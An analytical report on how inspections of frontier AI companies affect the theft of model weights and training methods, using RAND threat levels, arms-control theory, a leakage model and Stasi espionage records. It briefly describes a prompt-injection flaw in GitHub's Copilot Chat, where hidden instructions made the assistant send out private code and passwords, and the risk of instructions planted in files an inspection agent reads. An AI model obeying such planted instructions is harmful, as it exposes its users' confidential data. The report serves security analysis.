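# How well inspections protect the confidential technology of frontier AI companies

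## What AI companies keep secret and who inspects them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each holds technology that it does not want competitors or foreign governments to have, but outsiders increasingly inspect these companies. Specialist organisations test the models for dangerous abilities, auditors certify the companies' information security, and European regulators can demand access by law. Some authors propose going much further, with rival companies or rival states inspecting one another. Here, "inspection" means any arrangement that gives outsiders a right to examine a company's premises, systems, records or staff.

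Inspectors may find a security weakness before a thief does, but inspections also expose confidential information to more people. Whether inspections make the companies' secrets safer depends on which effect is larger, and that depends on the kind of secret.

### Weights, insights and data

The most obvious thing to steal is a finished model. A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, points out that thieves can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further for their own purposes) and put it to work straight away, without doing any research of their own. But because the weights are in a single file, a company can keep them on a few secured servers and restrict who has access.

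Algorithmic insights are much harder to define. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, cheaper or easier to deploy. Some concern training itself, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Others are applied after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months.

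A single insight usually exists in several places. The recipe for a training run may be in the code on a developer's laptop, in an internal document, in a chat thread and in the heads of the people who worked it out, so a rival can get it by hacking, copying a file or asking the right person. An insight's importance doesn't make it harder to steal. Experts at RAND's workshop thought the transformer's central mechanism was compact enough that an overheard phone call could have revealed it. A long, complex training pipeline is safer because nobody can memorise it.

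Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can detect an insight by observing the product. Once the first reasoning model went on sale, everyone could see that a model could be made to work through a problem before answering. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible sign. Inspections therefore pose the greatest risk to insights that the product does not reveal, because an inspector could see what rivals cannot already learn.

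A stolen training method can improve every later model its new owner builds, so in some respects it is worth more than any single weight file. But only an organisation with enough computing power, data and engineers can use it. A criminal gang would have to sell the method, while a rival AI company could start using it immediately. This is one reason why inspection by rivals raises more alarm than inspection by, say, an accounting firm.

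The remaining big asset is training data, the text, images and other material a model learns from. A thief can copy a raw dataset as files, just like weights. The methods for selecting and cleaning the data count as algorithmic insights.

The legal concept of a trade secret can apply to all these categories. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives the two general requirements in US law. First, the information must be secret, meaning that the public does not know it and the firm treats it as confidential, for instance through security measures and confidentiality agreements. Second, it must have commercial value *because* it is secret. Weights, architectures, training data and system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives its model) can all meet both requirements. Business strategy and the knowledge that some approach does not work can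 also qualify, and so may the fact that a company is pursuing a certain capability.

This breadth affects inspections. A company that let inspectors in without binding them to confidentiality could weaken its own claim to have kept the information secret. And because courts often settle what counts as a trade secret only after a dispute, a company can nearly always argue that the answer to an unwelcome question is one. The law also restrains governments that collect secrets. Hattingh cites *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had handed over under a promise of secrecy. The ruling does little, however, about officials who remember what they read and later change jobs.

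### Two questions inside the word "protect"

The question of whether inspections protect AI secrets can mean either whether they reduce theft or whether the inspections themselves are safe. An inspection can reduce theft by finding weaknesses that the company then fixes, or by deterring thieves who fear detection. The amount of leakage it removes is its *protective effect*. *Inspector leakage* is the amount that reaches a rival through the inspectors or through the access that the company set up for them. Evidence about one is very little help in estimating the other, since an inspection that leaks nothing may also lead to no fixes.

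Both need a baseline, because AI companies also lose secrets through theft, departing employees, suppliers and published research. This *background leakage* is what rivals would obtain without inspections. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals obtain ten valuable secrets a year from a company that nobody inspects. Inspections then lead the company to close gaps through which three of the ten would have escaped, but one other secret leaks through an inspector. The company now loses eight secrets a year, so the inspections have protected it on balance. If four secrets had leaked through inspectors, the total would be eleven, and the company would have been better off without inspections.

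Secrets differ in value, so simply counting them is not enough. Fixes to server access mostly protect model weights, whereas what inspectors remember is more likely to be an insight. A company's methods could therefore become less secure even as its models become better protected.

Designing an inspection also involves a trade-off between the two effects. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine how much auditors should see, from organisation charts to codebases, logs and infrastructure. Access to the technical material gives better assurance but increases the security risk. An auditor who reads only the policy documents will leak little of value but will miss servers where the policy is not enforced.

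### Who inspects, and for what

Inspections of AI companies differ in who carries them out, how much the inspectors see and what they are trying to find.

| Kind of inspection | Who inspects | What they see | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Auditing or security firms, usually under contract to the company | Security policies, records and settings; sometimes the systems themselves | Weak defences against theft, usually judged against a written standard |
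| Safety evaluation | Specialist organisations or government institutes | Mainly the model's behaviour, sometimes before release | Dangerous abilities, deception, safeguards that fail |
| Embedded evaluation | Outside assessors who work inside the company | Close to what an employee sees | Whether the company's account of its risks and safeguards is true |
| Regulator's inspection | A public authority or experts whom it appoints | Documents and models that the law entitles it to examine | Breaches of the law, serious risks |
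| Mutual inspection | A rival company or a rival state | Whatever the two sides agree on, possibly premises and records | Whether the other side is keeping an agreement |

Only the security audit focuses mainly on theft. The outside checks that Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 were mostly narrow tests of models. METR assessed dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research looked for scheming and deception, and Irregular measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Such cyberattack tests don't measure the security of the company that built the model.

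The companies also held general security certificates, such as ISO and SOC 2, which cover an organisation's controls over information and so are relevant to theft. Beyond these, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered the companies' organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

A model that refuses every request for help with a chemical weapon may be just as easy to copy as one that complies. Gomez and colleagues therefore separate checks on the model from checks on the systems around it, including access controls, logging and the protection of weights, and stress that controls on the model do not protect its weights from theft. Most inspections of AI companies check the model. They help prevent theft only incidentally, if at all, for example when an evaluator studying a model notices that too many people can download it.

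How much access these inspectors get is also unsettled. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, evaluators and companies have no shared understanding of what "sufficient" access means, and the European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. What an inspection is called is therefore a poor guide to its risk, since two safety evaluations may differ more in what they expose than a safety evaluation and a security audit do.

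### What exists in late 2026

The main instrument in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company promises: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The first layer lists cybersecurity with biological and chemical threats as dangers to watch for in the models, and includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". None of the four layers mentions the theft of weights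 or trade secrets. The signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Accord does not require companies to report problems to regulators. An auditor could still come across poor security while checking that a company's controls work, but the four layers do not require auditors to look for it.

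Illinois goes further than the Accord, since SB 315 requires annual audits by law from 2028. An earlier Illinois bill, which Hattingh reviewed in 2025, gives an idea of what these auditors might do. It would have required each developer to hire a third-party auditor at least once a year, mainly to check whether the developer was following its own safety and security protocol, which is its written plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor would have examined defences against theft only as far as the company had included them in that plan.

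Europe has the strongest formal powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and appoint independent experts to do so for it. Article 78 requires the authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. RUSI nevertheless reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The duty in Article 78 gives an injured company a legal argument after a leak, but it does not show how well the Commission and its experts would protect a frontier developer's secrets in practice.

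The US and Chinese governments have looser arrangements with AI companies, neither of which is aimed at preventing theft. Under a US executive order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily let the government preview certain models before release. The threshold for which models are covered is classified. China has sent officials into its AI companies to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

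Mutual inspection between the United States and China has only been proposed. The most ambitious proposal, the whole-lab inspection put forward in August 2026, would give each country's inspectors physical access to the other's AI companies and read-only access to their records. In September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which includes any mechanism for verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Two months later, they added an understanding that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding is a statement of principle and does not provide for inspections.

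The politics do not favour a quick change. In June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models. In November Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Researchers are also still laying the groundwork. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, says that the possible methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need further research and testing.

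In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models through the interfaces that paying customers use, which gives far less access than reading a competitor's code or interviewing its staff. At the end of November 2026, there was no publicly known standing arrangement for AI developers to inspect each other's premises, systems or records. There is therefore no direct measurement of how many secrets such inspections would protect or expose, and any estimate has to draw on other kinds of inspection and other industries.

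## How an inspection can prevent leaks and how it can cause them

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), the AI Frontiers guest commentary that proposed whole-lab inspection, claims that inspections would expose little because a rival country can already steal AI companies' trade secrets. The inspections are meant to let the United States and China check that both are keeping to an agreed slowdown in AI development, not to prevent theft. But neither government is likely to accept them if it fears that the other's inspectors would take trade secrets, and the commentary offers its claim as an answer to that worry.

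### The case for letting a rival in

The read-only access to records would cover internal messages, work logs, code repositories and data on computing use. Inspectors could also question employees, examine hardware and use AI agents to search the records for violations. AI Frontiers argues that companies could arrange this easily, because most of them already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Read-only access would prevent inspectors from changing anything or starting a training run, but they could still learn a training method by reading the records.

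The argument that admitting a rival's inspectors would give away little is that secrets already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Even if a company closed those gaps, a foreign state could still bribe or coerce insiders, exploit flaws in networking software or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. On this view, if a country raced ahead, its secrets would soon reach its rival and bring the rival up to "algorithmic parity", so admitting the rival's inspectors "wouldn't represent much of a change from the status quo".

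Staff turnover shows that know-how travels easily, but an engineer who leaves one Californian company for another takes it to a commercial competitor, not to the Chinese government. Published research is no longer secret, and a Slack post reaches only colleagues until one of them passes it on. The point about espionage is more plausible, but a state that could steal a secret may not have done so, or may need years to do it. AI Frontiers gives no figures for how often such thefts succeed.

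The hardest step to accept is that theft already reveals as much as an inspection would. A spy or hacker usually gets only part of the information, such as one document or one repository. Inspectors with access to the whole lab would see the code, the discussions that led to it and the experiments that failed, and they could ask the engineers to explain anything unclear. So even if most individual secrets leak eventually, inspectors would get a more complete and current set.

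The slowdown itself would limit the damage from a leak, although AI Frontiers does not make this argument. Each side's inspectors could see whether the other side had used a copied method in a way the agreement forbids. But once the agreement ended, this protection would be gone and the inspectors would still know what they had learned.

AI Frontiers prefers human inspectors because the technical alternatives are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), largely agrees that they are not. It describes six ways of checking an AI agreement, three of which rely on features inside AI chips or on devices attached to them. States could probably circumvent those three until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence need little preparation. But Baker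 and colleagues also want verification to keep models, data and code confidential, and warn that without restraint it could compromise sensitive information. An interview or a narrow whistleblower programme would reveal much less than permanent access to a code repository. The lack of ready technology is therefore a reason to use human inspectors, but not necessarily to give them access to everything.

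### Why enough access to verify may be enough to harm

Arms control raised the same problem long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when an agreement to stop would leave both sides richer. They point out that a state could settle the other side's fear of cheating, the usual explanation, by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. States refuse because inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

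Their formal model has two states. One can arm in secret, and the other can attack it, arm in response or offer a deal. In any period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ, after which everyone can see the new weapons. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. Cheating therefore comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, that probability is 0.55. The deal deters cheating when this probability, multiplied by what the cheater would lose, is at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming.

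This sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, because access improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state would be foolish to allow that much access. A deal based on inspections needs a level of access between the two, which is impossible if the minimum is higher than the maximum.

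In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat and even if monitoring was imperfect. Agreement fails because inspectors also pick up other information, and the inspecting state cannot convincingly promise not to use it. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm, as they could under mutual inspection.

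Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence includes Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was supporting plots against him, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure it would also have shown it how to reach him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, almost always at sites tied to Saddam's security. Many American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. The conventional explanation for the obstruction is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite later research that found no evidence for this.

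Between the two world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They did not agree to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it did not want others to find out that its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". In both cases, the secret at risk was mainly a military weakness. An AI company's secrets are mostly know-how, which a rival can use without attacking anyone. Inspecting an AI company involves the same kind of trade-off, but these cases do not show how much know-how an inspector could learn.

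The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, concludes from their work that inspectors have to see more when forbidden uses of a technology are harder to tell from permitted ones, and that they learn more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is more closely integrated with other activities.

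AI does badly on both counts. A forbidden training run uses the same chips, buildings and staff as a permitted one, so to tell them apart an inspector may need to read the code and examine the data, which are trade secrets. AI Frontiers compares whole-lab inspection to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but checking a limit on post-training (the stage after a model's main training run) might require reading the method itself.

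Checking other AI rules requires less access. AI Frontiers suggests looking for hidden projects by tracking chip production, chip sales and electricity use, and by studying satellite images. Outsiders can find a large data centre this way without permission. How much a check exposes therefore depends on what the agreement limits. Checking a cap on the number of chips would expose far less than checking a ban on certain research.

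Researchers disagree about what this means for AI treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expects AI treaties to face the same problem of protecting sensitive information as nuclear ones. It adds that governments would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons while AI security remains a low priority. *The Manhattan Trap* considers AI arms control in general unlikely to succeed, but argues that a deal on superintelligence could work without an ideal balance between transparency and security.

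Coe and Vaynman suggest avoiding this problem by having a third party do the inspecting and report only whether each side is complying. This works only if the rival cannot infiltrate the third party, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

### A break-even point for inspector leakage

Coe and Vaynman disagree with AI Frontiers less than they seem to. They assume that the inspected side still has secrets, while AI Frontiers assumes that this side cannot keep its secrets for long. Which argument applies to AI companies depends on background leakage. The small model below, whose numbers are only illustrative, shows how strongly.

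Take one secret and one rival. Let B be the chance that the rival gets the secret within a year if nobody inspects the company. Inspections remove a share r of that chance, leaving B(1 − r). But the secret can now also reach the rival through the inspectors or the access made for them, with probability e. The company keeps its secret only if it escapes by neither route, so the chance of losing it is

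1 − (1 − B(1 − r))(1 − e)

Inspections make the secret safer if this is smaller than B. Rearranging gives the condition

e < Br / (1 − B + Br)

The better a company already protects a secret, the more trustworthy its inspectors have to be. Suppose that inspections remove a quarter of B, so r is 0.25. If B is 0.4, the break-even value of e is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14. For a well-guarded secret with a B of only 0.05, it is about 0.013. Inspectors with a 5% chance of leaking would lower the yearly risk from 40% to 33.5% in the first case, but raise it from 5% to about 8.6% in the second.

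An estimate of r can easily be too high if it ignores how thieves respond when a route is closed. Suppose a thief can try ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. If inspectors get the company to close three routes, the chance falls by about a quarter, to about 0.30, which gives the r of 0.25 used above. But this assumes the thief does not try harder on the other seven. A determined thief would, so closing three routes might reduce the risk by much less than a quarter.

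AI Frontiers does not claim that whole-lab inspectors would improve a company's security. If r is zero, inspections add e(1 − B) to the yearly risk, which is never negative. The table shows how this added risk changes with B, for inspectors who rarely leak and those who usually do.

| Background chance B | Break-even e if r = 0.25 | Added risk if r = 0 and e = 0.1 | Added risk if r = 0 and e = 0.9 |
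|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.855 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The last column applies to whole-lab inspection, because the inspectors would work for the rival government and anything valuable that they read and understood would probably reach it. With B at 0.4, the chance of losing the secret within the year would rise from 40% to 94%. The added risk is small only in the bottom row, so the claim that companies have little to lose is true only if B is close to 1.

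The chance that a secret leaks also depends on the period considered. A secret with a 40% chance of leaking each year has a 92% chance of leaking within five years. Even if a rival will eventually get nearly everything, admitting its inspectors can still do significant harm by giving it secrets sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. A rival that learns a training method three years late may already have discovered it independently, or a better method may have replaced it.

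In the model, a secret counts as lost no matter when in the year it leaks, and leaking part of a method counts the same as leaking all of it. Both simplifications make whole-lab inspection look better than it is, because inspectors would probably learn more than thieves would, and sooner.

The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that the two routes are independent. It would overstate the damage if inspectors mostly saw what spies had already taken, and understate it if inspectors mostly saw what spies had failed to reach. Competitors, foreign governments and criminal gangs also differ in how easily they can steal a secret and how much they can do with it, so each needs its own B and e.

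### Which weaknesses an inspector could find

How well an inspection prevents leaks depends on how thieves get in and whether an inspector could notice the weakness first. RAND has produced the most detailed list of routes into an AI company. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and others, defined five levels of attacker and five matching levels of security. Each security level is meant to stop most attackers at the matching level and includes the measures of the levels below it. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended both sets of levels from weights to algorithmic insights.

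| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation | Examples of what the security level adds for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important devices; internal test models kept off the public internet |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing research only with those who need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
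| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but better access | Formal compartments for sensitive research; monitoring of unusual staff behaviour |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; strict rules on international travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting; no remote work on protected insights |

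Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers may already meet the first two levels and could begin work on the third today. Meeting the upper two would change how a company works and might require government help. They say only that even level 5 defences "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. This supports AI Frontiers' view that a determined state is very hard to keep out. The most capable states can each run more than 100 level-4 operations a year, but these are spread over every target that interests them, so the figure does not measure the chance that any particular AI secret will leak.

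The report lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain an insight. Of these, 38 come from the 2024 report, and the other six, including elicitation and looking over someone's shoulder, are specific to insights.

Twenty experts helped assess the routes, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Two weeks before the workshop, they received worksheets for rating how feasible each route was and how well security measures would work. RAND's researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They then compared the attackers' rated abilities with the rated strength of the defences, and used the resulting "gap scores" to adjust the security levels.

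The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often each route succeeds. One chapter of the report says that experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale, but another says that experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5. Most participants came from security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. Their backgrounds also influenced their opinions. Some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted that expensive physical protections were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential.

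RAND did not ask whether an inspector could detect each weakness, but its descriptions of the routes allow a rough sorting.

| Category | Routes | Could an inspector find the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Often. Missing updates are easy to see, but unknown software flaws are not |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 3 | Often. Exposed passwords and excessive permissions leave records, but an employee's gullibility is harder to test |
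| Breaking the access controls | 2 | Sometimes. Outdated encryption is visible, but a key stolen from another organisation may not be |
| Going around the access controls | 2 | Usually. These are wrong settings and stray copies of sensitive data |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Sometimes. A coding assistant with too much access is visible, but poisoned training data may look normal |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Hardly. Bribery, extortion, seduction and elicitation happen out of sight |
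| Surveillance and network access | 9 | Sometimes. A screen facing a window is obvious, but a distant microphone is not |
| Physical access | 9 | Often at the company's own sites, but rarely in homes and hotels |
| Suppliers | 4 | Sometimes. An inspector can check the list of suppliers, but may miss tampering before delivery |

Inspectors are most useful when a weakness leaves a record. A company may have forgotten an old server or left sensitive code on a researcher's laptop, and an inspector who compares its policy with its systems can find both. According to the 2024 report, as cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub contain unprotected passwords or similar secrets, many of which an automated search can find. Inspectors are less useful against software flaws that only an attacker knows about, because nobody can produce a list of them.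 A 2017 RAND study found that such flaws stay out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

People are harder to inspect than servers. An auditor can confirm that departing employees sign confidentiality agreements and return their laptops, but cannot erase what they remember or listen to their first conversation with a new employer. Elicitation is even harder to inspect for, because a skilled questioner makes the exchange feel like ordinary shop talk and the employee may never realise that anything has leaked. The workshop participants considered human intelligence the most serious threat to insights, and it is also the threat inspectors can do least about. Inspections should therefore protect weights better than insights.

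The experts also thought that any attacker, even an amateur, could use some routes, including exposed credentials, wrong settings, social engineering (tricking staff into helping), former employees and compromised software from suppliers. Inspectors could find many of the first two and some of the compromised software. Fixing these should reduce theft by amateurs and ordinary criminals. It would do less against a state agency, which can switch to bribery or surveillance, so the same inspection could have a much lower r for a state agency than for an amateur.

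### How the inspection itself becomes a route

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list contractors and consultants with access to technical systems among the suppliers through whom secrets can leak. An outside inspector also fits this description. A rival could bribe or blackmail an inspector, or get its own agent a job at the inspection firm. Unlike an outsider at a conference, that agent would be inside the company and have a legitimate reason to ask detailed questions.

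Being on the premises also makes it easier to see confidential information. In experiments at 46 companies in eight countries in 2016, hired testers saw sensitive information on screens and desks in 91% of their attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The study did not focus on AI companies, and what the testers saw may have been much simpler than a training method. But a short visual explanation of an algorithm can fit on a whiteboard.

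The inspectors' systems create further risks even if the inspectors are honest. Inspectors may need accounts, exported logs and copies of documents, and companies often guard copies less carefully than originals. An account that can read every repository is more useful to a hacker than one that can read a single project. The inspectors' list of unfixed weaknesses would also be worth stealing.

AI Frontiers' idea of having AI agents search a company's records would add a newer risk of leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with broad access can show people information they aren't allowed to see. In 2025, researchers demonstrated this kind of leak in GitHub's Copilot Chat coding assistant. Through a flaw called CamoLeak, hidden instructions could make the assistant send out code and passwords from private repositories. A search agent for inspectors would need protection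 from similar tricks, because employees or attackers could plant instructions in the files it reads.

Inspections conflict most with RAND's main recommendation for protecting insights, which is to divide them into compartments so that few people know the whole. At level 4, encryption between compartments should limit even a planted spy to one area of research. At level 5, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, but an inspector of the whole lab would need to cross all of them. Giving each compartment its own inspectors would limit what any one inspector could learn, but if they all worked for a rival government, that government could combine their reports.

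## How much rival firms and states steal without inspections

Whether inspections make a company's secrets safer depends heavily on B, the chance that a rival would get a given secret within a year anyway. Estimates of the total damage from industrial espionage help little in estimating B. For the United States, *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder and colleagues, 2010) cites figures from around 2000 that range from $45 billion to $300 billion. In 2013 the FBI put the yearly cost at about $19 billion. Even an accurate total would not show how many secrets thieves took, or how many there were to take.

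Spy records, surveys and court cases provide better evidence, though each captures only part of the leakage.

### What East German informants took from the West

The most complete record of industrial espionage comes from the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. Its foreign intelligence branch logged the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West sent home, and the database survived the regime's fall by luck. It lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989.

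*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) matched records of East German industrial espionage from 1970 to 1989 to the total factor productivity of East and West German industries. Total factor productivity measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The paper estimated that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War, so a ratio of 35%, for example, would have been about 30%.

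Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper sets out the method in detail. Stasi evaluators had tagged each item with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors, so that an item tagged "microelectronics", for instance, counted towards computers and electronics. For each sector, they then compared the items that arrived over three years with the change in the productivity gap over the next three. In simplified form, their equation is

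change in gap = ρ × (items ÷ output) + η × (difference in patenting) − θ × (current gap) + sector effect + year effect + error

The gap is the difference between the logarithms of West and East German productivity, and ρ is the effect of espionage. Patent applications are a proxy for each country's own research. The sector effects remove lasting differences between sectors, such as textiles and chemicals, and the year effects remove shocks that hit every sector at once. The regression therefore tests whether East Germany caught up faster in a sector after its spying there had yielded more items than usual. The working paper's estimate of ρ was −0.049, so an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by about 0.069, or roughly 7 percentage points.

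The Stasi may have sent more spies into industries where East Germany already expected to catch up, in which case the estimated effect of espionage would include progress that was coming anyway. Glitz and Meyersson checked for this in two ways. They first used only the variation that came from informants already active in 1970, whose placement could not reflect later plans. The estimated effect grew slightly, to −0.066. They then used the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs, and the estimated effect was −0.121. West German counterintelligence may have worked hardest in the sectors that were about to advance fastest, which would exaggerate this second figure, so Glitz and Meyersson prefer their original, more cautious estimate.

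They also ran the comparison for 18 other developed countries, none of which received the Stasi's information. The Stasi's reports had no clear effect on any of these countries' productivity gaps. The only result close to statistical significance, for Luxembourg, pointed in the opposite direction. If the reports had merely tracked the ups and downs of West German industry, they should have appeared to affect these gaps too.

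The evidence that espionage helped East Germany is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the benefit is less certain. The 2017 working paper estimates that the productivity gap in 1989 would have been 0.061 wider without espionage, or a productivity ratio about 5.9% lower. The published figure is more than twice as large.

### Why a few items mattered most

In 1980 the Stasi began grading the items it received. According to the working paper, evaluators graded about 40% of all items. Of those, 2.8% got the top grade, "very valuable", and two-thirds were graded "average". Glitz and Meyersson filled in missing grades from each informant's average and estimated the effect of each grade separately. The coefficient was about −3.6 for top-graded items, compared with −0.049 for items in general. Items graded "average" or "valuable" had no measurable effect.

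The likely reason is that few of the more than 8,600 items that arrived in a typical year contained anything both new and usable. The grades were an imperfect guide, since low-graded items seemed to help more than average ones, which is hard to explain. But the published paper also attributes the gains mainly to a small number of high-quality items.

By the same logic, the theft of a single training method could erase much of an AI company's lead, while the theft of hundreds of other files might not. If ungraded items were as likely to be very valuable as graded ones, the Stasi received about 240 very valuable items a year from all its sources in the West.

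The thief's abilities also mattered. The effect of espionage was about −0.39 in the quarter of cases where East German productivity was closest to West Germany's, and −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the quarter where it was furthest behind. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what the spies sent. If AI development follows the same pattern, a company just behind the leader would gain far more from a stolen method than one several years behind.

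Espionage did not close the gap with West Germany, however, even in computers and electronics, where East Germany spied the most. Informants supplied 100,279 items on the sector, three times as many as on chemicals, the next most popular target. West German productivity in the sector went from about 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to about 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that without espionage the 1989 figure would have been about 6.6 times. This is evidence against the argument in AI Frontiers that theft would soon bring a rival to "algorithmic parity", but it is not conclusive, because a planned economy under a trade embargo may have been unusually bad at turning stolen designs into products.

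Stealing a particular secret could also take a long time. In November 1986 the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. The deliveries that the historian Kristie Macrakis traced came between May and September 1988, at least 18 months later. One request is weak evidence about the average. But the Stasi missed the one-year limit that B uses even though it had a large network and had made electronics a priority.

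The database is not enough to calculate B, because it records what the informants delivered but not what they tried and failed to get, and nobody knows how many valuable secrets Western companies had in total. Items in the database also did not have to be trade secrets. Glitz and Meyersson acknowledge that spying has since moved from human informants towards hacking, which could make theft cheaper and faster than it was for the Stasi.

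### Leaks that break no law

B also includes what rivals learn lawfully by hiring a competitor's staff, reading its publications or taking its product apart. In some industries, these routes may account for most of B.

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield made the first systematic attempt to measure how fast such information spreads, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. These averages cover information that reached rivals by any route, so they do not separate spying from hiring or reverse engineering. A rival that knows how a process works may also still be unable to run it. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) still described the evidence on how well firms can keep rivals from profiting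 from their inventions as "scattered and unsystematic".

Some know-how reaches rival firms through ordinary conversation. In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), von Hippel explains that engineers turn to their counterparts at competing firms because much specialised know-how is never published and can be slow and expensive to work out from scratch. The person most likely to have the answer is often someone who makes a similar product elsewhere.

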